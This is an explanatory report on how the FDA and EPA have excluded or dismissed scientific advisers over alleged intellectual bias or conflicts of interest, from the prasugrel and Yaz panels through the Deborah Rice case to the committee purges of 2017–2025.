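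In February 2009 the FDA's heart drugs committee met to consider prasugrel, a blood thinner that Eli Lilly and Daiichi Sankyo planned to sell as Effient. The companies' main trial, TRITON-TIMI 38, compared it with the standard drug, clopidogrel, in 13,619 patients. Most had had a heart attack or a similar emergency and were about to have a narrowed artery opened. Public Citizen's *Letter to FDA About Safety of Prasugrel (Effient)* reports that 9.3% of patients on prasugrel had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 11.2% of those on clopidogrel, but that prasugrel also caused more bleeding. Excluding bleeds linked to bypass surgery, 21 patients on prasugrel bled to death, compared with five on clopidogrel.

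Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai, had joined the committee that January. The previous November he had presented five abstracts reanalysing the trial. According to MM+M, a trade magazine, he concluded that the benefit was smaller than the usual analyses implied and came mainly from a reduction in nonfatal heart attacks, which he thought arguably not the most important outcome. This was a reasonable point. Public Citizen noted that 60% of those heart attacks happened within a day of the procedure to open the artery, and most of these were rises in cardiac enzymes without symptoms.

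The FDA cleared Kaul for the 3 February meeting and put him on the roster. Four days before the meeting, Lenzer reports, Lilly called the agency and suggested that he had an "intellectual bias." John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that staff learned of the abstracts the same day. They decided they could not settle the question in time. Two days before the meeting, they encouraged Kaul to stay home so that he wouldn't fly across the country only to find out on arrival that he couldn't take part. The panel voted 9 to 0 to recommend approval.

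#### The FDA's explanation

At first Jenkins said that the FDA had not excluded Kaul but had run out of time to vet him. Some people took this to mean that Kaul had withheld information, and Jenkins thought the FDA's own press statement might have given that impression. He corrected it in an interview for The RPM Report's *Prasugrel Backlash Doesn't Deter Kaul* (2009), saying that Kaul had submitted all the required paperwork and answered questions promptly.

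Later in February Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, admitted that removing Kaul was a mistake. She said that staff should have consulted senior officials and that the agency had since decided Kaul did not have an unreasonable bias (Perrone, 2009, *FDA Admits Error In Barring Doctor From Panel*). The FDA also conceded to Representative Maurice Hinchey that the staff involved had no authority to remove Kaul on their own, according to a Hinchey press release cited in CBS News' *FDA Admits It Was Wrong to Ax Critic of Lilly's Effient*.

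Jenkins gave the clearest account of what the agency was looking for. He told Rawson that he had read the abstracts and found nothing that would let someone say in advance that "we already know how he's going to vote." This test is easier to apply than a test of open-mindedness, but it can wrongly exclude people who are predictable because they have carefully studied strong evidence. Kaul, like Furberg, had already analysed data that the panel was about to see.

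Woodcock denied that Lilly's call had led to the removal. Lilly said it had simply made the FDA aware of Kaul's history with the drug. Outsiders can't tell how much the call mattered, but if staff remove an adviser whenever they lack time to assess a complaint, companies have an incentive to complain at the last minute.

#### Whether his absence mattered

Woodcock pointed out that nine competent experts had still advised the agency, and Kaul's vote could only have made the result 9 to 1. But a panel also gives the agency its reasoning, which Kaul might have influenced more than the vote. The members advised against limiting prasugrel's use in patients over 75, although 1.0% of that group bled to death on prasugrel, compared with 0.1% on clopidogrel. Public Citizen thought Kaul was perhaps the member best placed to press them on such risks.

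Few other critics attended the meeting. The FDA had not invited anyone from its drug safety committee. Some of its own reviewers feared that prasugrel might promote cancer, but their concerns reached the panel only through the briefing documents and one official's presentation. Jenkins replied that the FDA's cancer specialists doubted the signal was real and that the agency can't force dissenting staff to speak. Nobody can know what difference Kaul's presence would have made. Rawson argued that the FDA and Lilly would probably have been better off with a 9 to 1 vote with a strong dissent, because a unanimous vote without the main sceptic persuaded few of the agency's critics.

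#### Congress and the new screening

Within weeks, Representatives Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak wrote to Lilly and the FDA about the case and asked the agency to brief them by 12 March, according to BioCentury's *Daiichi Sankyo, Eli Lilly cardiovascular news* (2009). Pink Sheet's *Prasugrel Intellectual Bias* reported that the FDA had meanwhile changed how it screened advisers for intellectual conflicts. Woodcock said that everyone involved now knew the procedures and that she could "pretty confidently say" it would not happen again.

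Kaul returned to the committee in March to review two other drugs, including rivaroxaban, which also prevents clots. The FDA approved prasugrel later that year with a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind.

The FDA's response addressed who should check for intellectual bias and when. Public Citizen had also asked the agency to publicly define intellectual bias. A definition would have been more useful, since the staff who removed Kaul and the senior officials who later cleared him had read the same five abstracts and reached different conclusions.

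Jenkins insisted that the agency applied its policy to both sides, and would have treated a loud supporter of prasugrel the same way. Steve Nissen, a former chair of the committee, had publicly supported approval and was a likely guest at the meeting, but he told Rawson that he had recused himself. This is limited evidence of even treatment, because the FDA never had to remove him.

### Sidney Wolfe and the Yaz vote

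The next major dispute came in December 2011, when two FDA committees met jointly to consider Yaz, Yasmin and other birth control pills containing the hormone drospirenone. They had to judge whether these pills caused more blood clots than older ones, and whether their benefits still outweighed their risks. The members had ten large studies to compare. The three funded by Bayer, the manufacturer, found similar clot risks, while the other seven pointed to a higher risk with drospirenone.

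Sidney Wolfe, who directed Public Citizen's health research group, sat on the drug safety committee. Less than 48 hours before the meeting, an FDA official called to tell him he could not take part because of an "intellectual conflict of interest." Wolfe said in a statement that day that the official cited his group's newsletter, which told readers not to use either pill. The newsletter first gave this advice because the pills can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and later because of the clots as well.

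The FDA offered Wolfe a few minutes in the public session, which he refused. After he objected to the decision, the agency offered him a seat at the table where he could speak but not vote, like the drug industry's representative, and he refused that too. But *FDA Responds to Conflict of Interest Uproar* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that he eventually served as a non-voting member, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind. The FDA said that members need to report relevant information about their conflicts promptly, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Intellectual Bias Policy Takes Wolfe Off Contraceptives Safety Review*. But Wolfe's newsletter was public, and the agency had promised after the Kaul case to check for conflicts earlier.

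The FDA had a better argument against Wolfe than against Kaul. Kaul had criticised one trial's analysis, whereas Wolfe's group had already answered the panel's question in its newsletter. Wolfe would have failed Jenkins's test, since almost anyone could have guessed his vote. He had earlier stood aside from four reviews, but in those cases his group had petitions pending, and a petitioner shouldn't help make the ruling it has asked for.

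Wolfe's best reply concerned the other members, many of whom were doctors who had presumably decided, on the same published studies, whether to prescribe these pills to their own patients. Their opinions might have been as firm as his, but the FDA didn't ask about those opinions because the doctors hadn't published them. The 1992 committee would have distinguished Wolfe from these doctors, since its definition of bias covers members whom the public identifies with a view. Still, a rule that applies only to published opinions mainly affects which experts reveal theirs.

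#### The members with industry ties

The panel voted 15 to 11 that the pills' benefits outweighed their risks. A month later, journalists for a US magazine and the *BMJ* revealed that at least four voting members had past ties to companies with a stake in the result (Washington Monthly, *The Yaz Men*, 2012). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, then gave the details in a letter to the FDA's commissioner, *FDA Advisors on Yaz and Yasmin Have Industry Ties* (2012).

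Paula Hillard, a gynaecologist at Stanford, had the strongest tie to Bayer, which had paid her for consulting in 2010. Stanford said she received under $10,000, attended two Bayer meetings that year, in October and November, and did no work for the company in 2011. The acting chair, Julia Johnson, had run four trials for Bayer or a company it acquired, the last in 2008, and said she received no personal funding. Anne Burke had disclosed research funding from Bayer in 2008. Elizabeth Raymond had run a study for Barr, a generic drug maker, and submitted the results a month before Barr signed a licensing deal with Bayer.

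All four said they had told the FDA about their ties. Johnson, Burke and Raymond denied that the ties had affected their votes, and Hillard declined to comment on that. All four voted that the benefits outweighed the risks. The table shows how the result would change with different members, assuming Wolfe would have voted no.

| Who votes | Benefits outweigh risks | Benefits do not |
|---|---|---|
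| The actual panel | 15 | 11 |
| The panel plus Wolfe | 15 | 12 |
| The panel without the four | 11 | 11 |
| The panel without the four, plus Wolfe | 11 | 12 |
| The four vote the other way | 11 | 15 |

Taking away Wolfe's vote therefore did not decide the result by itself. Excluding the four members would have produced a tie, so reversing the majority would have required both excluding them and counting Wolfe's vote. Lenzer wrote that excluding the conflicted members would have reversed the vote, but she counted five of them. The fifth had agreed to consult for Bayer and told reporters that the company never followed up. Excluding her as well would have reversed the vote, 10 to 11, only if she had voted with the majority.

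The majority depended on people with past industry ties, but that doesn't show that the ties influenced them. Four voters picked at random from the 26 would all have been in the majority about 9% of the time, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. Specialty is another possible explanation, since at least three of the four were academic gynaecologists, who see what unwanted pregnancies do to their patients and may give more weight to a pill's benefits. Burke said that the risk of clots was moderately higher but still lower than in pregnancy, and that she was not sure the pills needed to come off the market. One vote isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A study of 221 FDA meetings by Public Citizen's own researchers found only a "weak relationship" between some kinds of conflict and votes, according to the Pink Sheet.

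#### Two standards

The better complaint is that the FDA treated the two kinds of interest differently. The impartiality rule automatically covers consulting work for one year after it ends. If the November 2010 meeting was Hillard's last work for Bayer, that year ended only weeks before she voted. No such time limit applied to Wolfe's newsletter. The FDA could still have questioned Hillard's impartiality under the rule's catch-all provision. It may have done so and then authorized her to take part, but outsiders can't know because the agency doesn't publish those decisions.

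Jill Hartzler, an acting associate commissioner, defended the panel in January 2012. She said that the FDA had found no financial interest that would have barred any member, and that critics misunderstood the law on what it could disclose. She also said that the agency had cut waivers from 15% of meeting participants in 2007 to 1% in 2011. The drop suggests fewer serious conflicts, but it also leaves the public with less information, because the FDA publishes a member's interests only when it grants a waiver, and it granted none for the Yaz meeting. The public knew Wolfe's leaning because he had published it, and learned of the other four members' ties from reporters.

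POGO asked the FDA to set the vote aside and convene a new panel. The agency refused in September 2012, as Gaffney (2012) reported in *Consumer Advocacy Group Fires Back at FDA Over Transparency of Advisory Committees*. Hartzler replied that the final decision belonged to the FDA, which had reviewed the evidence and still judged that the pills' benefits outweighed their risks. In April, the FDA had warned that drospirenone pills may carry a higher risk of clots than some others, and it had required new labels. The panel had voted 21 to 5 for a label change, though it preferred to call the evidence "conflicting."

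### The 2016 draft guidance

The FDA continued to limit advisers in this way. Michael Carome, who succeeded Wolfe at Public Citizen, sat on a committee on custom-mixed drugs and told Lenzer that the agency had several times let him speak but not vote. He had to announce at the start of each meeting that he had a conflict, and he always added that his organisation strongly disagreed. In 2016 the FDA removed Kim Witczak, a consumer representative, at the last minute from a panel on Pfizer's stop-smoking drug varenicline. She had sued Pfizer over an unrelated matter more than a decade earlier.

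That June the agency's draft *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation* (2016) explained how it handles an *appearance issue*, a circumstance that could make a reasonable person doubt an adviser's impartiality even though the adviser has no disqualifying financial interest. Before each meeting, members report their interests on a confidential form, along with anything else that might create an appearance issue. Staff then apply the impartiality rule's tests and either exclude a member who raises doubts or authorize the member to take part, with or without limits.

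It is unclear whether this process covers opinions. The FDA listed circumstances that could fall under the impartiality rule's catch-all, such as a close friendship with a patent holder, a past lawsuit against the company, or having been a subject in a trial of the drug. The list doesn't include published opinions or criticism of a product, but the agency said only that the listed circumstances "could" count, so staff can add others.

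Two passages come close to the Kaul and Wolfe cases. The first describes a member who sits on the board of a nonprofit that receives donations from the drug's maker. If the nonprofit has taken no position on the product, that favours letting the member vote, which implies that a position would count against it. But the appearance issue in this example arises from the donations. Public Citizen's newsletter involved no money from Bayer, so the example would not have settled Wolfe's case. The second passage gives the principle that members should not review their own work, which would stop an investigator from judging her own trial. Kaul had reanalysed someone else's trial, so the principle would have applied to him only if the panel had been reviewing his abstracts.

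The draft also departs from the 1992 advice on roles. It allows the FDA to let a member join the discussion without voting, or only give a presentation and answer questions about it. The FDA offered Wolfe the first of these roles and imposed it on Carome. That role lets the committee hear an expert's knowledge, but a forceful member who can't vote may still sway those who can.

Public Citizen and seven other groups objected that the FDA's draft guidance on appearance issues would encourage the agency to go on excluding people for "intellectual bias." Public Citizen's *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues* says that staff routinely use the phrase when they screen members, although it appears nowhere in the draft. An adviser can't prepare for, or contest, a standard that the agency hasn't written down. The omission may also have suited the FDA,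 which would otherwise have had to explain how a bias differs from a conclusion.

Medical schools had a similar complaint for different reasons. In its comment, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2016) reported that faculty members whom the FDA had turned away found the process "arbitrary," "inconsistent" and "vague." The association asked for a decision tree and better explanations for the people affected. But it opposed encouraging committee members to disclose their authorizations voluntarily, because some would disclose and others would not, which would mislead the public. The FDA had still not made the guidance final in March 2026, when its web page still labeled the document "Not for implementation."

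The FDA has one binding regulation that mentions bias. It allows the agency to remove a committee member for good cause, including a demonstrated bias that interferes with giving objective advice. Removal is a much more severe step than recusal, which affects only one matter.

### What the GAO found in 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined the system from 2024 to 2026 after senators raised concerns about industry influence on the two committees that review opioid painkillers. The GAO counted 17 meetings of those committees between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each meeting, for a total of 496 invitations.

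| Outcome | Opioid committees | 17 other drug committees |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 17 | 107 |
| Invitations | 496 | 2,566 |
| Recusals | 15 (3.0%) | 123 (4.8%) |
| Financial waivers | 1 (0.2%) | 51 (2.0%) |
| Appearance authorizations | 7 (1.4%) | No separate figure |

The figures for the other committees run only to September 2024. The opioid committee's only waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA published that waiver before the meeting but kept the seven appearance authorizations confidential.

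These numbers provide little information about intellectual conflicts. The GAO counted as recusals only people who missed a meeting because of a potential financial conflict, so its total would not have included the removals of Kaul and Wolfe. An authorization might concern a spouse's job, an old grant or an opinion, and the published figures don't separate these cases. The FDA also relies on members' own disclosures and does not check them against other sources, which it considers unreliable or not directly relevant. Nobody outside the agency can therefore say how often it excludes advisers for their views, or whether it excludes critics more often than supporters.

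The rules on financial conflicts are not public either. A 2012 law required the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews members' financial interests that fall short of a legal conflict, but more than 13 years later it had not done so. Its earlier guidance laid out ten steps for deciding whether a member had a conflict and could still take part, but the agency withdrew it in 2019, planning to update it. By July 2025 officials were reviewing a draft replacement internally and had no date for publishing it.

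The auditors also found a gap in how the FDA handles witnesses. The agency doesn't publish how it decides whether a guest speaker has a conflict or an appearance issue, and it can let such a speaker present without a formal waiver if the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. Of the 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made statements about their financial interests. The 1992 committee had wanted full public disclosure for any expert the FDA moved from voter to witness. The GAO recommended that the agency set a deadline for the overdue guidance and publish its current methods for both members and speakers, and the health department agreed.

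### Industry representatives and the new expert panels

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. He cited low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts. These representatives openly speak for manufacturers, cannot vote, and are exempt from the conflict rules because nobody expects them to be neutral.

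The change is therefore likely to affect appearances more than decisions. It would not have changed the Yaz vote, because the members with ties were voting members whom the FDA had presented as independent. The change is also narrower than it sounds, because federal law requires the committees that advise on approving new drugs to include an industry representative.

In 2025 the FDA also began to seek advice from what it calls expert panels, and it held five meetings of them that year. Its website describes them as roundtables of independent scientists who review evidence and recommend regulatory action. The agency holds that FACA does not cover these panels, so it does not accept any legal duty to balance their views. The GAO did not review how the agency checks panellists for conflicts.

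The sharpest criticism followed a July 2025 panel on antidepressants in pregnancy. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called it "alarmingly unbalanced" and said only one of its ten experts had defended the drugs' importance to pregnant patients. Critics made a similar complaint about that month's panel on hormone treatment for menopause, where most speakers favoured wider use. Makary had argued for wider use in a 2024 book. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warnings from those treatments.

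The health department's spokesman rejected the charge of one-sidedness as an insult to the independent scientists who took part. But the obstetricians had complained about who was missing from the panel, and had not accused the panellists of dishonesty. Even sincere experts with no industry money can give an agency a lopsided account of the evidence if it invited mostly people who agreed. The FDA had taken away Wolfe's vote because he had published a view on a drug, yet by 2025 a published view did not keep someone off an expert panel.

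## How has the EPA treated reviewers accused of bias?

In 2007 the EPA deleted a reviewer's comments months after her panel had finished its work. This went further than the FDA's disputes over advisers, which were mostly about who could take part in a meeting. Since 2017 EPA leaders have remade the agency's standing science committees several times, each time saying they were protecting independent advice.

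### How EPA peer review works

When EPA scientists draft an assessment of a chemical, the agency asks specialists who did not work on it to criticise the draft. It sends them a list of questions, called the *charge*, such as whether the methods are sound, but does not ask them what policy to adopt. The staff then revise the draft, deciding which criticisms to accept.

The EPA has three main ways to get such a review from a panel. It can use one of its own advisory committees, which are subject to FACA. The two best known are the Science Advisory Board, with about 50 members, and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, whose seven members advise on limits for six common pollutants. The EPA can also pay the National Academies, usually for the most contentious subjects. Most often, at least in the 2000s, it has paid an outside organisation to assemble a panel. That organisation has to choose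 the reviewers itself, because FACA might apply if the EPA chose them.

Reviewers on these outside panels are not government employees, so neither section 208 nor the impartiality rule covers them. The *Peer Review Handbook* (EPA, 2015) explains that contract terms and federal purchasing rules serve a similar purpose. Contractors ask candidates about their jobs, consulting and research funding over the past two years, assets worth more than $15,000, and any public statements on the subject. An EPA contracting officer then decides whether there is a conflict or an appearance of one, and may consider earlier statements and testimony.

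The 2006 edition of the handbook was blunter, advising staff generally to avoid experts who had made public pronouncements on an issue or had clearly "taken sides." It also noted that totally independent reviewers are hard to find, and suggested that a reviewer could address doubts by disclosing past involvement at the start of a meeting. Staff could therefore cite it either to exclude an outspoken expert or to keep one.

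The EPA kept reviewers with known leanings off some panels but not others. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Improve Its Process for Establishing Peer Review Panels* (2009), the Science Advisory Board could seat such a reviewer and balance that person with others, because its panels tried to reach a consensus. Contractor panels did not seek consensus, so the agency left such people off. This reasoning is debatable, because reviewers who write separate comments have less power over one another than members who must agree on a text, and agency staff can compare one partisan's comments with the others and discount them.

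### Deborah Rice and the flame retardants

In 2006 the EPA was assessing four polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs), flame retardants used in electronics and mattresses. For each one it planned to set a *reference dose*, the amount a person could safely swallow every day for a lifetime. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, which ran the review, chose five reviewers and made Deborah Rice the chair. Rice, a toxicologist at Maine's public health agency, had earlier assessed chemical risks for the EPA.

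Bialek (2009) later reconstructed the events for the EPA's inspector general in *No Violations Found Regarding Removal of Comments from an External Peer Review*. In October 2006 Rice filled in a disclosure form that asked whether she had made public statements or taken positions on the chemicals. She ticked "No," but noted elsewhere on the form that she had written a review of their health effects for Maine's legislature.

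On 15 February 2007 she testified to the legislature in support of a ban on deca-BDE, one of the four. The *Bangor Daily News* reported that she had no doubt the state should eliminate it. The next day the Oak Ridge institute emailed the reviewers to check that nothing had changed, "particularly financial changes," and she replied, "No Changes." The panel met on 22 February, and the EPA posted all five reviewers' comments in March.

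In May the American Chemistry Council, the trade association for chemical manufacturers, complained to George Gray, who ran the EPA's research office. In its letter, the council called Rice "a fervent advocate of banning deca-BDE," according to the Center for Public Integrity, and asked the agency to base its assessment on other people's data and opinions. Gray's staff read the newspaper article but did not obtain the testimony. Rice confirmed the article's substance by phone. The staff found no evidence that she had influenced the other reviewers, who had made many of the same points, but agreed that her comments should be removed.

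Gray met the council in June. On 14 August the EPA replaced the report with a version that left out Rice's comments, and an official phoned her the next day. In *Testimony of Deborah Rice, Ph.D* (2008), Rice told Congress that the agency had said it would remove only her comments on deca-BDE. It instead deleted her name and her comments on all four chemicals, and sent her nothing in writing. After the council wrote again in September, the agency added a note that it had excluded one reviewer's comments because of "the perception of a potential conflict of interest."

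#### Three accounts of the problem

The council accused Rice of prejudgment, saying she had a policy preference that had no place in an independent review. A spokesperson told Chemistry World that the panel's leadership was not impartial enough to review the data fairly. This is a reasonable worry about someone who has publicly urged a ban.

Gray gave a different reason at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in September 2008. He said that Rice had not followed the disclosure rules, so her comments did not belong in the record. Rice answered that she had not connected her work in Maine with the EPA review, according to Chemistry World.

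Her main reply was that "having an informed scientific opinion constitutes neither bias nor conflict of interest." Otherwise, she argued, only people who knew nothing about a chemical could review it. She said she had no opinion on deca-BDE's hazards until Maine asked her to study them. She also said the two jobs differed, because Maine wanted to know whether safer substitutes existed, while the EPA wanted to know how much of each chemical was safe.

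The disclosure failure was the EPA's strongest argument. Rice's "No" was doubtful when she ticked it and wrong by the time she confirmed it. But she had mentioned her report for the legislature on the same form, and the email asking for updates stressed financial interests. The EPA's remedy also didn't fit the problem, because the agency could have addressed a missing disclosure by publishing her testimony beside her comments and letting readers judge both.

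Her distinction between the two questions only partly holds. According to the newspaper, she also told legislators that deca-BDE was a persistent toxin that breaks down into dangerous compounds, and the panel was assessing its hazards too. Her conduct on the panel is better evidence of whether she was biased. She testified that she alone had at first criticised a design feature of the studies behind the EPA's doses, and that the council made the same criticism. This is a single example that she chose herself, but the council offered little evidence that she was biased. By her account, it showed only that it disagreed with her about one of deca-BDE's effects.

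Deleting the comments did not get the industry the result it wanted. In June 2008 the EPA set the reference dose for deca-BDE at 7 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The council's witness at the hearing preferred a National Research Council figure of 4 milligrams, about 570 times as high. In late 2009 the EPA and several manufacturers agreed to phase the chemical out.

#### Reviewers with industry ties

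Environmental and consumer groups compared Rice with another member of her panel, the consultant Richard Bull. NRDC's *Coalition letter to EPA re PBDE peer review* (2008) reported that the National Academies asked Bull in 2004 to resign from a committee on perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel. He had not disclosed that Lockheed Martin was paying him as a consultant in a lawsuit over perchlorate pollution. The EPA kept him on the flame retardant panel three years later.

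The comparison shows that the agency could overlook a past failure to disclose. But Bull's known conflict concerned another chemical and another company, while Rice had testified about a chemical on the panel's agenda. The groups' legal argument, that FACA made bias a reason to seek balance and not a reason for removal, was also weak because FACA does not normally cover a contractor's panel.

Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House committee, asked the council why it had not objected to panellists with industry ties. He also asked the EPA for records of every case in which it had removed, or considered removing, a panellist for bias, according to Chemistry World. A trade association can hardly be expected to object to reviewers with ties to its own industry, but the EPA had a duty to check all the reviewers. It acted on a complaint from the industry it was regulating without checking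 the others in the same way.

#### What the inspector general found

The EPA had asked its inspector general to examine the affair in April 2008. Bialek concluded the following January that the agency had broken no law, regulation or guidance. This finding means less than it seems to, because no statute governed contractor panels and the handbook, which was only guidance, covered how to choose reviewers but not how to handle complaints made afterward.

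Nobody at the agency had written down the decision or the reasons for it, and the explanations changed. Officials told investigators they had acted because Rice did not disclose her testimony. They told the council and the public that the problem was a potential conflict of interest, and told Dingell it was a potential appearance, or an actual lack, of impartiality. Outsiders could not check whether the EPA had followed its policy, because it was unclear which policy the agency was following.

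In April 2009 the inspector general's office made seven recommendations, including that the EPA define a lack of impartiality, keep signed explanations of its choices, and write a procedure for late complaints. The agency agreed and added guidance on impartiality to its peer review handbook that year. Since 2013 it has also invited the public to nominate reviewers for contractor panels on influential documents and to comment on the candidates. A trade association can now object to someone like Rice before she does the work, and her supporters can respond. In May 2026 the agency's web page, *EPA's Peer Review Handbook 4th Edition, 2015* (2015), still described that edition as the most up to date.

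### Clean air advisers who had taken sides

The EPA was more relaxed about outspoken members of its own committees. The agency's Office of Inspector General examined 47 appointments to two clean air committees and their panels in *EPA Can Better Document Resolution of Ethics and Partiality Concerns* (2013). One adviser had co-written a 2006 article that called the agency's proposed limits on fine particles "lax," and later chaired the panel that reviewed those limits. The auditors thought the agency should have explained the appointment in writing.

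In its reply, the EPA said that public pronouncements fell outside the federal ethics rules because an opinion is not a relationship. It added that its advisers usually dealt with general standards, not particular companies. The auditors thought the impartiality rule's catch-all might still apply. The director of the office that ran the committees told them she worried only when a member had advocated a specific limit outside committee work. By that standard, Rice's support for a ban might have counted against her, but her scientific papers would not have.

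The same audit dealt with government grants, which many academic advisers held and on which policy was firmer. The White House budget office had told agencies in 2004 that a scientist who wins a research grant in open, peer-reviewed competition can generally give that agency independent advice on other projects, because officials have little power over the research once they have awarded the money. The auditors applied this view, and the EPA repeated it in its 2015 handbook. A grant could still cause a problem if a committee was reviewing the work the grant had funded. Consulting contracts raised more concern because the EPA could direct the consultant's work.

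### The ban on grant holders

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, reversed the policy on grants by directing that nobody receiving an EPA grant could sit on an EPA advisory committee. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years, and that advisers should choose between the grants and their committee seats.

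The idea has some logic, since a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise the agency that awards it. But this supposed bias has no obvious direction, because an EPA grant pays for a study whether or not it finds that a pollutant is harmful. The ban also did not exclude scientists paid by regulated companies, and it exempted employees of state, tribal and local governments that received EPA grants.

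EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt did not disqualify advisers for taking public positions. He appointed Michael Honeycutt, the chief toxicologist at Texas's environmental agency, to chair the Science Advisory Board, although Honeycutt had publicly disputed that a stricter ozone limit would improve health. University researchers with EPA grants could not serve on the board, even if they had never stated a view on ozone.

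Scientists and advocacy groups sued in Boston, Washington and New York. Judges in Boston and Washington at first dismissed the suits, but the challengers won three rulings in early 2020:

- In February Judge Denise Cote ruled in New York that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning its long-standing view of grants. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and justify it. In April she set aside the ban.
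- In March the First Circuit revived the Boston case, in its ruling that judges could enforce FACA's balance requirement.
- In April the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's argument that the directive was a matter for its own discretion. The judges found that the agency had not explained why it was departing from its earlier position, or considered that the ban might exclude some of its best-qualified advisers.

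The EPA announced in June that it would not appeal the New York ruling. The judges had faulted the agency for offering no evidence or argument that its earlier view was wrong. They had not held that a grant can never compromise an adviser, so a later administrator could try again with a better case.

In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, who succeeded Pruitt, dissolved the panel of about 20 specialists that had been helping the EPA's seven-member clean air committee review fine particles. In 2019 most of the committee's members advised keeping the existing annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and Wheeler kept it.

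### The 2021 dismissals

On 31 March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee, more than 40 people. He said he wanted to restore balance and scientific integrity. He cited the ban on grant holders, the loss of the specialist panels, and a 2019 report in which GAO found that the agency had skipped a step in its process for choosing members of these two committees.

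Regan let the dismissed members apply again, and two of the seven people he named to the clean air committee that June had served on the old one. Its new chair was Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a University of Washington biostatistician and a plaintiff in the Boston lawsuit. Like Honeycutt, she was appointed despite a public dispute with the agency's previous leaders.

Regan's reasons were easier to check than those the EPA gave in the Rice case, because a court had struck down the ban and GAO had published its findings. But they didn't justify dismissing every member, including those whom nobody had accused of anything. He could have appointed grant holders as terms ended and revived the specialist panels without dismissing anyone.

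Stanley Young, a statistician whom Regan had dismissed from the Science Advisory Board, sued that October. In *Young v. EPA* he argued that the new committees broke FACA because they lacked members from industry and were full of academics who had received EPA grants. In early 2022 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the committees, and Regan's appointees stayed in place until the next change of administration. Dismissals like these are hard to reverse because the official who appoints committee members can generally remove them at will.

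The new clean air committee reached a different conclusion on fine particles. All its members thought the limit of 12 micrograms was too weak, and most favoured 8 to 10. The EPA set it at 9 in 2024. New studies had appeared since 2019, so the change in members does not explain all of the difference.

### Since January 2025

In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA again dismissed all members of both committees. It said it wanted to reset them so that it would receive advice consistent with its legal obligations, and later said it was reversing their politicisation under Biden. It then asked the public for nominations.

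The Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee (CHPAC) has also gone months without members. It advises the EPA on dangers such as lead and pesticides, and the administration had given it a part in its "Make America Healthy Again" strategy. The agency asked for nominations in August 2025, but the members' terms ended in February 2026 without successors, according to Former CHPAC members (2026). The EPA missed its own deadline of 1 March. *EPA's children's health advisory committee languishes* (Borst, 2026) reported that the committee was still defunct in July. On 30 September the former members wrote to Administrator Lee Zeldin that it had not met for over a year. Leaving the committee empty rules out biased advice from its members, but it also prevents them from contradicting the agency.

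The changes have also affected the staff who carry out research. Graham (2026) reported in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that the agency had replaced its formerly independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's office. This could matter more than the choice of reviewers, because reviewers can only comment on the documents that staff give them.

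In 2025 the EPA put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter opposing its policies, and it later fired some of them. *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters* (Borst, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers called the firings illegal. The EPA had again removed people for taking a public position, although these were employees and not outside reviewers.

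The EPA (2026) reported in September on how it was carrying out Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science," which calls for unbiased peer review and science without conflicts of interest. Pruitt, Regan and Rice's critics could all have endorsed those words, which don't by themselves settle whether a grant, a consulting fee or a published opinion counts as a conflict. The American Chemistry Council's *Championing Balanced Rigorous Peer Review and Stakeholder Engagement Processes* recommends that reviewers be fully independent of the EPA office that issues an assessment. If the agency applied that standard to grants, it could bring back something close to Pruitt's ban.

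### Telling a rule from a pretext

Each administration since 2017 has defended its changes as a way to get more independent or less political advice. All of them may have meant it. Outsiders can't see their motives, but they can check whether officials wrote the rule in advance and applied it to all sides, and whether anyone else could review the decision.

| Decision | Written in advance? | Applied to all sides? | Reviewable? |
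|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting Rice's comments, 2007 | Partly. The form asked about public statements, but no rule covered deletion | Doubtful. The EPA acted on an industry complaint about one reviewer | Poorly. Nobody recorded the reasons at the time |
| Ban on grant holders, 2017 | Yes, but with the current members in view | No. It ignored industry money and exempted state employees | Yes, and courts rejected it |
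| Dismissals, 2021 | No, although Regan published his reasons | All members lost their seats, but he alone chose the new ones | Partly. A judge declined to block the new committees |
| Dismissals, 2025 | No | All members lost their seats, but the new leadership controlled the replacements | Weakly, since the agency gave only general reasons |

Writing a rule down helps only if officials don't already know whom it will affect. Pruitt published his directive after counting the grants of the people it would exclude. If the EPA had adopted a rule on public statements in 2005, before anyone complained about Rice, that rule would have been more credible than one devised in response to the complaint.

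A rule can be worded the same for everyone and still be applied unevenly. Dismissing a whole committee treats its members equally, but the advice then depends on who replaces them. An outsider can judge whether the rule was applied to all sides by checking whether the new members include people who disagree with the administrator, and whether the administrator's allies had to meet the same conditions as everyone else.

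Judicial review mattered most in practice. The ban on grant holders was overturned because the EPA had to defend its reasons in court, while Rice's comments stayed out of the report even though the agency gave conflicting explanations.

An honest decision can fail this test because officials sometimes face a problem that no rule foresaw. A bad rule can also pass it. For example, the EPA could announce in advance a ban on reviewers who had published an opinion on the chemical, enforce it against both industry consultants and environmentalists, and allow appeals. The rule would be principled, but, as Rice warned, it would leave the agency with reviewers who knew very little about the chemical.

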